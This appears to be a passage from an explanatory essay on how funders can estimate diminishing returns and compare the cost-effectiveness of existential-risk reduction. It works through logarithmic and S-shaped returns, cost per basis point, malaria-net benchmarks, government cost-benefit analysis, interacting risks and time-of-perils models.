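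If the lowest plausible difficulty is *a* and the highest is *b*, the chance of success after spending *x* is

*P*(*x*) = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is the marginal effect:

1 / (*x* ln(*b*/*a*)).

These are logarithmic returns. In the example, ln(*b*/*a*) is about 6.9, so each doubling of total resources adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total rises from $2 million to $4 million or from $200 million to $400 million.

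| Already committed | Chance of success | Average gain per $1 million (percentage points) | Gain from the next $1 million (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| $100 million | 67% | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| $500 million | 90% | 0.18 | 0.03 |

These figures apply before any work begins, so the 1.4 allows for the one-in-three chance that the first $10 million will be enough. If researchers have already spent that money and failed, the problem must take more than $10 million to solve, and the next million has a 2.1% chance of solving it. If they have spent $100 million and failed, the next million has about a 0.43% chance.

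An even spread is only an approximation, since most people would consider the middle of the range more likely than the ends. Cotton-Barratt suggests using it when the funder would not give any tenfold range more than about a 30% chance, and the example is just over that limit. The width of the range affects the result less than *x* does, since stretching the range from three orders of magnitude to six only halves the marginal effect, while a tenfold error in *x* changes it tenfold.

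### Counting other people's money

It is tempting to use the amount spent so far as *x*. But as Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defines it, *x* is all the relevant work that will be done before the solution is needed, including work that other people have yet to start. Suppose funders have spent $10 million on the problem above, and governments and companies will add $190 million before the deadline. The foundation's extra million then adds about 0.07 percentage points to the chance of success, a twentieth of the 1.4 it would calculate from past spending. (An earlier deadline leaves less time for others to contribute, which is why Cotton-Barratt used the rule to compare work aimed at early and late arrivals of advanced AI.)

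Future spending is uncertain, and using its average gives the wrong answer. If the total is equally likely to be $20 million or $380 million, it averages $200 million, but the foundation's $1 million has an expected effect of 0.38 percentage points, about five times what it would be if the total were certain to be $200 million. Nearly all of that effect comes from the case where few others contribute. The foundation should therefore average the marginal effects across its forecasts, as Cotton-Barratt advises, and pay particular attention to the chance that the expected money never comes.

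### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Many charities and donors compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the method, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours developed a version with numbers. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, tractability is called "solvability". The three factors multiply to give the benefit of an extra dollar:

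(benefit / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar).

The first factor is scale, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition, whatever the shape of the returns. The equation is useful when returns are logarithmic, because tractability is then the same at every level of spending. In that case, for a problem whose solution is worth *S*, scale is *S*, tractability is 1/ln(*b*/*a*) and neglectedness is 1/*x*.

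Suppose solving a large problem would remove 100 basis points of existential risk this century, and the problem will receive $100 million from others. Solving a smaller one would remove 30 basis points, and it will receive $10 million. If doubling the resources would solve an expected 10% of either problem, that doubling gains 10 basis points for $100 million on the large problem and 3 for $10 million on the small one. The small problem offers 0.3 basis points per million dollars, compared with 0.1 for the large one. (The next million does somewhat better than these averages, by the same factor for both problems.)

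80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. At the low end of its tractability scale, doubling spending solves 0.01% of the problem; at the high end, it solves 100%. The low end is hard to reconcile with the derivation above, in which even a 1% gain from a doubling would require the difficulty to be spread over about 30 orders of magnitude. A score that low more plausibly reflects doubt that the problem can be solved at all, or a judgement that the budget will still be far too small after the next doubling.

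The result also depends on how the analyst defines the problem. 80,000 Hours says that "combating malaria" will look better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of the larger problem. That difference is real, but someone who wants to promote a project can also define its problem so narrowly that almost no one else appears to be working on it. The analyst has to use the same definition for scale and neglectedness, and should account for related work that helps by accident. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of neglectedness and lowers the tractability score instead.

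A foundation funds individual projects, and an excellent project in a crowded field can do more good per dollar than a typical one in a neglected field. *Factoring cost-effectiveness* therefore separates the quality of a cause from the quality of an intervention within it. A foundation that can directly estimate the effect of a particular grant does not need the three factors.

### S-shaped curves and thresholds

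The logarithmic rule assumes that we know little about how much a solution will cost. If we know the cost roughly, we should expect returns to follow an S-shaped curve, with early spending achieving little, spending near the likely cost achieving a lot, and later spending adding little again. Suppose the foundation thinks a problem will probably take about $100 million to solve, with a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of two of that. (This assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) An extra million on top of $10 million adds only 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success, while an extra million on top of $100 million adds 0.6. The next dollar therefore does about 20 times more good in the better-funded field, whereas the logarithmic rule implies it would do less good there. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped success function in their model of when to spend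 money on AI safety.

A known minimum amount of work has a similar effect. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with one part known to take 1,000 units of work and another part of unknown difficulty, so less than 1,000 units can't complete it. A vaccine programme might be like this if it needs a factory as well as a discovery, because a partly built factory produces no vaccine.

A small donation toward a large fixed cost can still have value. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and other funders will contribute between zero and $200 million, with every amount equally likely. An extra million from a foundation has a 1 in 200 chance of being the million that gets the factory built, and so does each further million until the foundation has given $100 million. Expected returns are therefore constant over that range, though the foundation needs a way to get its money back if the total falls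 short.

Organisations have a minimum viable scale too. A research group may need a director, a laboratory and a few years of secure funding before it produces anything. Charities often describe such needs as a "funding gap", the amount they still have to raise. *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Dalton, 2017) distinguishes this gap from a returns function, which shows how much good an organisation does at each level of funding. The returns function is more useful to a donor who may cover only part of the gap. A reply to Dalton in *Returns functions and funding gaps* suggests that the charity evaluator GiveWell may know enough about some budgets to see where the function's slope changes sharply, for example between money that builds a charity's capacity and money that lets it do more of its existing work.

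### Scarce staff and work that opens new work

The logarithmic rule treats resources as a single quantity, but a field can have plenty of money and too few people who know how to use it. Suppose a field's effective resources are proportional to the square root of money times staff. Doubling only the money then raises effective resources by 41%, which in the earlier example adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 10. If every project needs an experienced leader and all the leaders are busy, more money for projects adds nothing until someone trains more leaders.

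80,000 Hours judges how crowded a problem is by whichever input, such as money or workers, makes it look most crowded. A problem that receives $10 billion a year and has 1,000 full-time workers therefore counts as crowded because of the money. That may be right for a donor, but it could discourage a skilled researcher from joining a field that badly needs researchers.

Early work can also make later work more productive. A $1 million study of which seaweeds grow in dim, cold water produces no food itself, but it could raise a later $10 million farming trial's chance of success from 20% to 30%. The benefit depends on someone paying for the trial. Cotton-Barratt has observed that more work in a field often increases the number of questions people are working on, which counts against the idea that a field has a fixed stock of problems that runs out. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase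 when very little has been done on a problem, but thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas.

### Evidence from research and grant-making

The derivation describes what a funder should expect from one problem. To argue that whole fields will actually follow the same curve, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of their problems are spread over several orders of magnitude and are largely unrelated to the benefits of solving them. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first ten solutions, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten.

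The pattern holds even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers worked on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the one before. The marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the return after 200, where the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. The fit was worse as the field neared completion. The rule predicts that the return should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, which may well be true of some existential risks.

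Real fields offer some support for the idea that each doubling of resources produces the same number of discoveries. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as one would expect if the idea were true. Cotton-Barratt found the same pattern in US drug approvals. According to Scannell, writing for the OECD, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It then rose modestly, though the newer drugs had fewer eligible patients on average.

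The drug figures fit logarithmic returns, but they have other explanations. Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* lists several, including companies' habit of adding money and staff when problems arise. Waste and harder problems both lower output per dollar, but a careful donor can avoid some of the waste.

Returns may fall more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. On a square-root curve, a tenfold increase in resources cuts the marginal effect to 32% of its former level, compared with 10% on a logarithmic curve. This could matter for existential risk, where many of the fields are new, although the number of good researchers is a rough measure of progress.

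Grant-makers use different curves to model diminishing returns, and these are modelling choices rather than measurements. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled returns to GiveWell's grants with a curve on which the marginal effect falls more slowly, in proportion to *x*^−0.375, where *x* is spending. On that curve, a tenfold increase in GiveWell's spending would reduce the marginal effect to 42% of its former level.

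According to the same post, returns are logarithmic if a funder can spend twice as much by accepting grants half as cost-effective. GiveWell's curve implies that halving the standard would allow about six times as much spending. Cotton-Barratt replied that a flatter curve seems reasonable when there are very many ways to do a little good. He still favoured the logarithmic curve for important research breakthroughs, but thought a funder who advertised for research proposals might find plenty of mediocre ones to support.

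None of this evidence measures returns to work on existential risk, where success is hard to observe. The possible shapes of the returns curve are also difficult to tell apart. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that progress towards a fixed upper limit can look logarithmic over a wide range of effort, and that explanations based on picking the "low hanging fruit" first largely assume the conclusion.

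### How the curve changes the ranking

The choice of curve can reverse a ranking. The table assumes the same curve for both problems from the earlier comparison. The large problem is worth 100 basis points and has $100 million committed, while the small one is worth 30 basis points and has $10 million committed.

| Shape of returns | Marginal effect at $100 million, relative to $10 million | Better use of the next $1 million |
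|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same | Large problem, by a factor of 3.3 |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 42% | Large problem, by a factor of 1.4 |
| Square root | 32% | Large problem, very slightly |
| Logarithmic, $1 million to $1 billion | 10% | Small problem, by a factor of 3 |
| S-shaped, centred on $100 million | About 20 times as high | Large problem, by a factor of about 70 |

A foundation that is unsure which curve is right should average the expected benefits across the curves, weighted by how likely each is, rather than use only the most likely one. If only the logarithmic and S-shaped curves are plausible, the next million gains 0.14 basis points on the large problem and 0.41 on the small one under the logarithmic curve. Under the S-shaped curve, it gains 0.57 on the large problem and less than 0.01 on the small one. The small problem is the better choice only if the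 foundation is more than about two-thirds confident that returns are logarithmic.

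## Comparing interventions in a common unit

Estimates of what an additional dollar would achieve use different measures, such as the reduction in extinction risk this century or in the annual risk of nuclear war.

### Units and how to convert them

The usual common unit is basis points of existential risk removed per billion dollars. Its inverse is the cost per basis point, so a project that removes 2 basis points per billion dollars costs $500 million per basis point. A reduction in extinction risk can also be expressed as lives saved. About 8 billion people are alive, so 1 basis point of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. If each person would lose 32.5 years on average, that is 26 million expected years of life.

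| Project | Basis points per $1 billion | Cost per basis point | Cost per expected life | Cost per expected life-year | Value relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $100 million | $125 | $4 | 100 |
| B | 1 | $1 billion | $1,250 | $38 | 10 |
| C | 0.1 | $10 billion | $12,500 | $385 | 1 |

The columns for lives and life-years count only people alive now and treat the catastrophe as immediate. An extinction 80 years from now would mostly kill people not yet born. A permanent dystopia might kill nobody, so there is no natural way to convert it into lives.

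Funders can also estimate the last column directly. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) describes asking several people how many times more valuable one project is than another, then placing all the projects on a single scale. The answers can expose inconsistencies, such as when someone thinks A is ten times as good as B, and B ten times as good as C, but A only 20 times as good as C. The method takes a lot of time, and outsiders may struggle to see the reasons behind the answers. It also can't give a cost per basis point until somebody estimates that for at least one project on the scale.

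### What people have proposed to pay

A price for a basis point of existential risk can mean several different things. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the lives at stake in one basis point are worth $2.6 trillion. If the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, a funder could pay up to $4 billion per basis point before those charities became the better choice. But a funder choosing among existential risk projects needs to know how cheaply the best of them remove a basis point. NunoSempere suspects that people have overvalued projects by confusing these figures, and gives the example of headphones that were worth at least $6,000 to their owner. The owner had no reason to pay that much because excellent pairs cost less than $500.

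In 2021, a question on the EA Forum asked how much money effective altruists should trade for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Linch suggested $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Khorton suggested $3.5 billion, which is 0.01% of the value of saving 7 billion people at $5,000 each. NunoSempere suggested upwards of $70 billion. Open Philanthropy had separately valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per 0.01%, but this was apparently a price at which the work would still beat global health, not the price it expected to pay.

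A quick way to test a price per basis point is to multiply it by the total risk. Ord's estimate of one in six is 1,667 basis points. Removing all of that risk would cost $33 trillion at $20 billion per basis point, or $167 billion at $100 million. Both sums are far more than the $3 billion to $15 billion that NunoSempere thought was available for reducing existential risk.

NunoSempere reviewed ten ways to set a funding threshold. Randomised trials and Shapley values, which divide credit among everyone who contributed to a result, would both need many copies of the world. Natural experiments, such as comparing people who narrowly won a fellowship with people who narrowly missed it, might occasionally be possible. Scoring projects with a checklist is easy, but a project with twice the score is not necessarily twice as valuable. Copying another funder's threshold is risky because that funder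 may know little more than the one copying it. The Long-Term Future Fund, one funder that could be copied, spent only about an hour on each grant.

The review recommends two methods without reservation. One is to estimate intermediate results, such as the number of research papers, adjusted for quality. The other is to use rough thresholds that make some decisions obvious, and NunoSempere proposes three:

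- **A bargain price.** If the whole $3 billion to $15 billion removed a total risk of 7% to 30%, the average cost would be about $5.4 million per basis point. A funder should eagerly accept anything cheaper.
- **A benchmark.** Training more technical AI safety researchers is an option that can absorb more money. The median estimate is $27 million per basis point, within a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.
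- **A ceiling.** The largest effort humanity could plausibly make might employ 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years. If it removed a 100% risk, the median cost would be about $3 billion per basis point, and a funder should reject anything more expensive.

All three depend on personal guesses, and NunoSempere wrote the analysis several years before publishing it. The benchmark assumes that AI safety workers have together reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, but nobody has measured this reduction. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the true reduction might be larger. The ceiling would exclude the biosecurity programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour, which costs at least $125 billion per basis point even at the highest risk estimate in their conference survey. They recommend it because they also count future generations.

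A funder's bar also depends on its budget. The charity evaluator GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to have enough money for every opportunity above it, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). With more funding on the way, it lowered the bar in 2026 from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it expects to add about $90 million in global health grants that year. The large funders of existential risk work do not seem to have published a comparable bar in 2025 or 2026, but the same reasoning applies to them, and the bargain price would double if the money available to them doubled.

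### Malaria nets as a benchmark

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared existential risk projects with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Its model valued people over the next 120 to 180 years equally and gave no weight to anyone living after that. The model covered twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million, which differed in their chances of having any effect and of doing harm.

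The nets saved about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000, or one year for $52. To do ten times as much good per dollar, an existential risk project had to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or one basis point for $667 million. Because the estimates are so imprecise, Rethink Priorities regards causes as competitive unless they differ by at least a factor of ten. By that standard, its three most cautious projects were competitive with nets. They removed 0.15 to 0.8 basis points per billion dollars, which made them from about two-thirds as good as nets to nearly five times as good.

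The 1.5 figure depends on whose lives are counted. Near that level, the model implies about 120 million years of healthy life per basis point, including some from preventing smaller catastrophes. Counting only the remaining years of people alive today gives 26 million per basis point, so a project would have to remove about 7 basis points per billion dollars to beat nets tenfold. A project that costs $500 million per basis point is clearly better than nets using the larger figure, but less than three times as good if only people alive today count.

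Including animals can change the comparison even more. Using its own estimates of how much hens can suffer or enjoy life, Rethink Priorities found that campaigns against battery cages achieved the equivalent of 1,132 years of healthy human life per $1,000. Only one of the twelve projects, which it considered implausible, was more than ten times better. With much lower estimates for hens, the figure was 73 years, so people can see how far they disagree by using a common unit, but they can't settle the disagreement that way.

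### Counting only people alive now

Some people think that preventing deaths matters but that creating happy people does not. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates what reducing existential risk is worth on this view. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so in an immediate extinction they would lose 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century and, following Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that spending $1 billion a year would reduce this risk by 1% in relative terms.

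The yearly risk would then fall from 1 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000, which would save 247,000 expected years of life for $1 billion, or about $4,000 each. Lewis also used ranges instead of single values for the inputs and estimated a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200. He concluded that this was probably worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much of rich countries' health spending.

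The mean cost per life-year can differ from the cost implied by the mean number of life-years saved per dollar. Lewis also reports an average saving of about 330,000 life-years per billion dollars, or $3,000 each. Both figures can be right. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 30,000, 300,000 or 660,000 life-years. The average is 330,000, or $3,000 per life-year, but the average of the three costs is nearly $13,000 because the worst case is so expensive. A foundation that wants to save as many expected life-years as possible should use the $3,000 figure. For the AI safety benchmark, the mean cost in NunoSempere's model was $94 billion per basis point, while the mean effect per dollar implied a cost of only $7.4 million.

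Lewis's baseline risk of 1% is low. With Ord's one in six and the same relative reduction, the mean cost falls to about $550 per life-year, still ten times the cost of nets. The assumed price of reducing the risk matters more. In a reply to Lewis, one reader supposed that AI had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that a one-time additional $1 billion would lower this risk from 10% to 9.9%. The cost would then be $125 per life, compared with about $130,000 in Lewis's main case. Of this difference, a factor of ten comes from the higher risk and a factor of 100 from paying once instead of every year for a century.

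This view also favours acting soon. If the foundation waits ten years, some of the people it wanted to protect will have died, and those born since will count for little or nothing. Also counting people who will exist anyway does not easily solve the problem, because small changes today affect who is conceived later, as Carl Shulman pointed out in another reply.

### What a government should pay

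Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $70 million to prevent ten expected deaths, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This is based on what people will pay for small changes in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. Economists estimate it by asking people directly or by studying their choices, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million and a low figure of about $7 million.

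Shulman and Thornley apply this method to their $400 billion package, which they expect to lower the risk of global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points:

1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
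3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes, and it would break even with a risk reduction of only 0.062 percentage points. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive in 2025. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The result is less secure if officials value years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the benefit in the cautious case is $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

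The foundation would judge the same package differently. Worldwide, the package would prevent at least 5 million expected deaths at a cost of up to $80,000 each, which is 16 times the $5,000 that a good global health charity needs. It would cost $40 billion for each basis point by which it reduces the risk of global catastrophe, and more for each basis point of existential risk. The United States can reasonably buy the package because the government usually pays far more than $5,000 to save an American life. The foundation should look for the cheapest items in the package, or spend its money persuading the government to buy the rest.

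Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures, because it does not rely on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, and cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package cost. Other countries would benefit too, so a coalition could sensibly fund a project too expensive for any one member.

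### Several risks at once

The benefit of removing one risk depends on the others. If humanity faces two independent existential risks this century, one of 10% and one of 50%, its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

| Change | Chance of survival | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10% risk only | 50% | 5 |
| Remove the 50% risk only | 90% | 45 |
| Remove the 10% risk after the 50% risk | 90% to 100% | 10 |
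| Remove both | 100% | 55 |

Removing the smaller risk is worth twice as much once the larger one is gone, because humanity is then twice as likely to survive to benefit. If removing the smaller risk costs $8 billion and the foundation requires at least 1 percentage point per billion dollars, the project meets that requirement only if someone else removes the larger risk. Adding the separate gains gives 50 points, which is less than the gain from removing both risks. For layers of defence against a single risk, such as prevention and refuges, adding the separate gains overstates their combined effect.

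Reducing a risk by one percentage point is also worth more when the risk is larger. Lowering the 50% risk to 49% raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points, while lowering the 10% risk to 9% raises it by only 0.5. The effect is much weaker with Ord's estimates, where a one-basis-point reduction in AI risk is worth about 11% more than the same reduction in a very small risk, such as asteroids. That difference is minor compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

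Catastrophes that leave survivors can interact in the opposite way. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, studied disasters that make people poorer and measured the benefit of averting them as the largest share of consumption society would give up to prevent them. In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so losses hurt more when people are already poor.

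If society does nothing, consumption is 1 now and 0.25 later, and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one catastrophe leaves consumption of 0.65 now and 0.325 later, for a total of −4.62. Averting both leaves 0.42 in each period, for a total of −4.73. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, which is more than the 35% cost, yet it does best by averting only one. After paying for the first, it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the second.

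Martin and Pindyck summarise their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *w* be the share of consumption society would give up to avert a catastrophe, τ the share it would actually have to give up, and η a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, assumed to be greater than 1. They define the benefit and cost in terms of welfare as

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−η) − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

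Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Once society has decided to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 only if *B*₂/*K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁. Society therefore cannot just start with the best project and work down the list. In one example with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to avert if society averts only one, but the best overall choice is to avert only the other two. Small projects can also affect one another's value when there are many of them. If society would give up 2% of consumption to avert each of many identical catastrophes and the cost is 1.5% each, it should avert only 17 of them when η is 2, and nine when η is 3.

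The two models differ because extinction leaves nobody to benefit from preventing another disaster, whereas a loss of income makes survivors more eager to avoid a further loss. The multiplying costs matter to a government considering sacrifices of several percent of national income, but they hardly affect a foundation with $1 billion, which is about a thousandth of 1% of the world's yearly output.

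### Mistakes in converting figures

The largest mistakes often involve time. Lewis's programme lowers the century's risk from 1% to 0.99%, or by 1 basis point, but it costs $1 billion every year. Over the century, that is $100 billion per basis point. Someone who mistakes the $1 billion for the total cost will think the programme is 100 times cheaper than it is.

A reduction in this century's risk is also different from the same reduction in all-time risk. If the risk is one in six in each of the next ten centuries, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving them all. Removing 1 basis point from the first century's risk raises that chance by only 0.19 basis points, because the later risks remain. An intervention that costs $1 billion per basis point of this century's risk therefore costs more than $5 billion per basis point of risk over the thousand years. If the same risk continues for longer,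 the cost per basis point rises further.

Analysts can also mix standards of value. Shulman and Thornley warn against counting the vast population of the far future in a project's benefits and then comparing the resulting cost per life saved with the limits governments use when spending to save their own citizens. Almost any project that slightly lowers extinction risk would fall within those limits, and most voters would reject the resulting spending. Shulman and Thornley argue that advocates should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis in proposals to governments.

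### Attitudes to risk and small probabilities

These comparisons all rank projects by their average result. A donor may also care how reliable a project is, and Rethink Priorities tested several forms of that concern. Two of its hypothetical projects remove nearly the same amount of risk on average, about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. If the more reliable project has any effect, there is a 10% chance that it raises the risk. For the other, that chance is 45%, but success brings a larger reduction. The table shows the approximate value of each project under each attitude to reliability, in years of healthy life per $1,000.

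| Attitude | Reliable project | Project that may backfire | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral towards risk | 190 | 200 | 19 |
| Averse to making no difference or doing harm, one formula | 2 | −60 | 20 |
| The same attitude, another formula | 30 | −40 | 16 |
| Averse to failing to lower the probability, or raising it (stronger version) | 130 | 40 | 16 |

A donor with the attitude in the second and third rows cares whether the money prevents a catastrophe. Even mild aversion of this kind makes the less reliable project worse than doing nothing. Whether the reliable project beats nets depends on which of two formulas is used for this attitude, so neither exact result deserves much weight. In the last row, lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as a success even if none was coming, and both projects beat nets.

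The last attitude makes more sense for a foundation. The people at risk care whether they survive, not which donor saved them. If every donor insisted on a good chance of personally preventing the catastrophe, nobody would fund projects that together could make humanity much safer. The chance of doing harm still deserves attention, especially because Rethink Priorities assumed that backfiring projects would usually raise the risk by less than successful ones would lower it.

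Some donors worry more about bad outcomes for the world than about wasting their own money. Rethink Priorities states that this attitude raises the relative value of existential risk work, but in its published scores, moderate aversion of this kind shrinks the reliable project's advantage over nets from a factor of ten to about 1.3.

Very small probabilities are a separate difficulty. A $100 million project that removes 1.6 basis points of risk per billion dollars has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some people prefer to ignore chances that small, partly to avoid "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can justify almost any demand for money. But with a fixed cut-off, the decision can depend on how projects are grouped. If the cut-off were 1 in 10,000, the foundation would reject ten such projects one by one but accept them as a single $1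 billion programme, which has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of success. A limit on the cost per basis point, such as NunoSempere's $3 billion, gives the same answer either way.

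## How later risks change the value of reducing risk now

Suppose the foundation prevents human extinction in 2050. This adds a century of human life if another catastrophe ends humanity in 2150, but a million years if humanity survives that long. The value of reducing extinction risk by one basis point therefore depends on later risks, which the foundation may have no way to reduce.

### When the risk never changes

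Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the simplest model of this problem to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing of value follows extinction, and the model leaves out catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent dystopia. The expected value of the future is then

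*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*, an increase of *fr*.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*.
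3. The programme therefore adds *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving the risk is worth 0.5*v* whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because a higher starting risk raises the programme's chance of preventing extinction and proportionally lowers the value of the future it would save. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% gives a 10% chance of saving a future worth 5*v*, while cutting it from 2% to 1% gives a 1% chance of saving one worth 50*v*.

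This is awkward for people who cite a high level of risk as a reason to spend more on reducing it. Measured in basis points, a high risk even counts against the spending, because an absolute reduction of *d* is worth *dv*/*r*. One basis point is worth 0.0005*v* if the risk is 20% a century and 0.05*v* if it is 0.2%. (A basis point may be cheaper to remove from a larger risk, which would offset some or all of the difference.)

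Removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, but *v* is still very large. If 10 billion people live through each century, *v* is a trillion years of life, and reducing risk by one basis point is worth 500 million years at a constant risk of 20% per century. That is about 20 times the figure when only people alive today are counted. At $1 billion per basis point, a year of life would cost $2, compared with $52 for malaria nets. At $125 billion per basis point, it would cost $250. A constant high risk rules out astronomical returns, but it does not by itself show that a cheap project is a bad one.

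*High risk, low reward* considers whether reducing risk now is worth more if later centuries are better or more populous than this one. If the *N*th century is worth *N* times the present century's value, *v*, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* at a constant risk of 20% per century and 50*v* at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of *N*, those figures become 4.5*v* and nearly 50,000*v*. Growth makes the most difference when risk is already low, because humanity is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit from it.

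The programme might also lower the risk in every future century. Permanently cutting the risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. If *r* is 20%, a 10% cut is worth 0.56*v*, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45*v*.

### When the danger soon passes

Reducing risk now is worth much more if the risk is about to fall, as in the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth 1,000*v*, counting this century. Reducing this century's risk by one basis point is then worth 0.1*v*, or 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20%.

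If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *V*,

where *V* is the value of the safe future that begins afterwards. The first term can never exceed *v*. Nearly all of any large value comes from the second term, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows because humanity has to survive every dangerous century to reach safety. The table applies the formula to one basis point, with a risk of 20% during the dangerous period.

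| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01*v* | 0.008*v* | 0.0018*v* | 0.0006*v* | 0.0005*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.1*v* | 0.08*v* | 0.014*v* | 0.0019*v* | 0.0005*v* |
| 0.01% | 1*v* | 0.8*v* | 0.13*v* | 0.015*v* | 0.0005*v* |

If safety comes only after 50 dangerous centuries, it adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk now, because humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching it. *High risk, low reward* compares this to the situation of a person who faces a 20% chance of dying every day. Spending heavily to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

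### Three mistakes in published estimates

Many published estimates assume a long future without allowing for the risks along the way. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) starts with a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the future would hold about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

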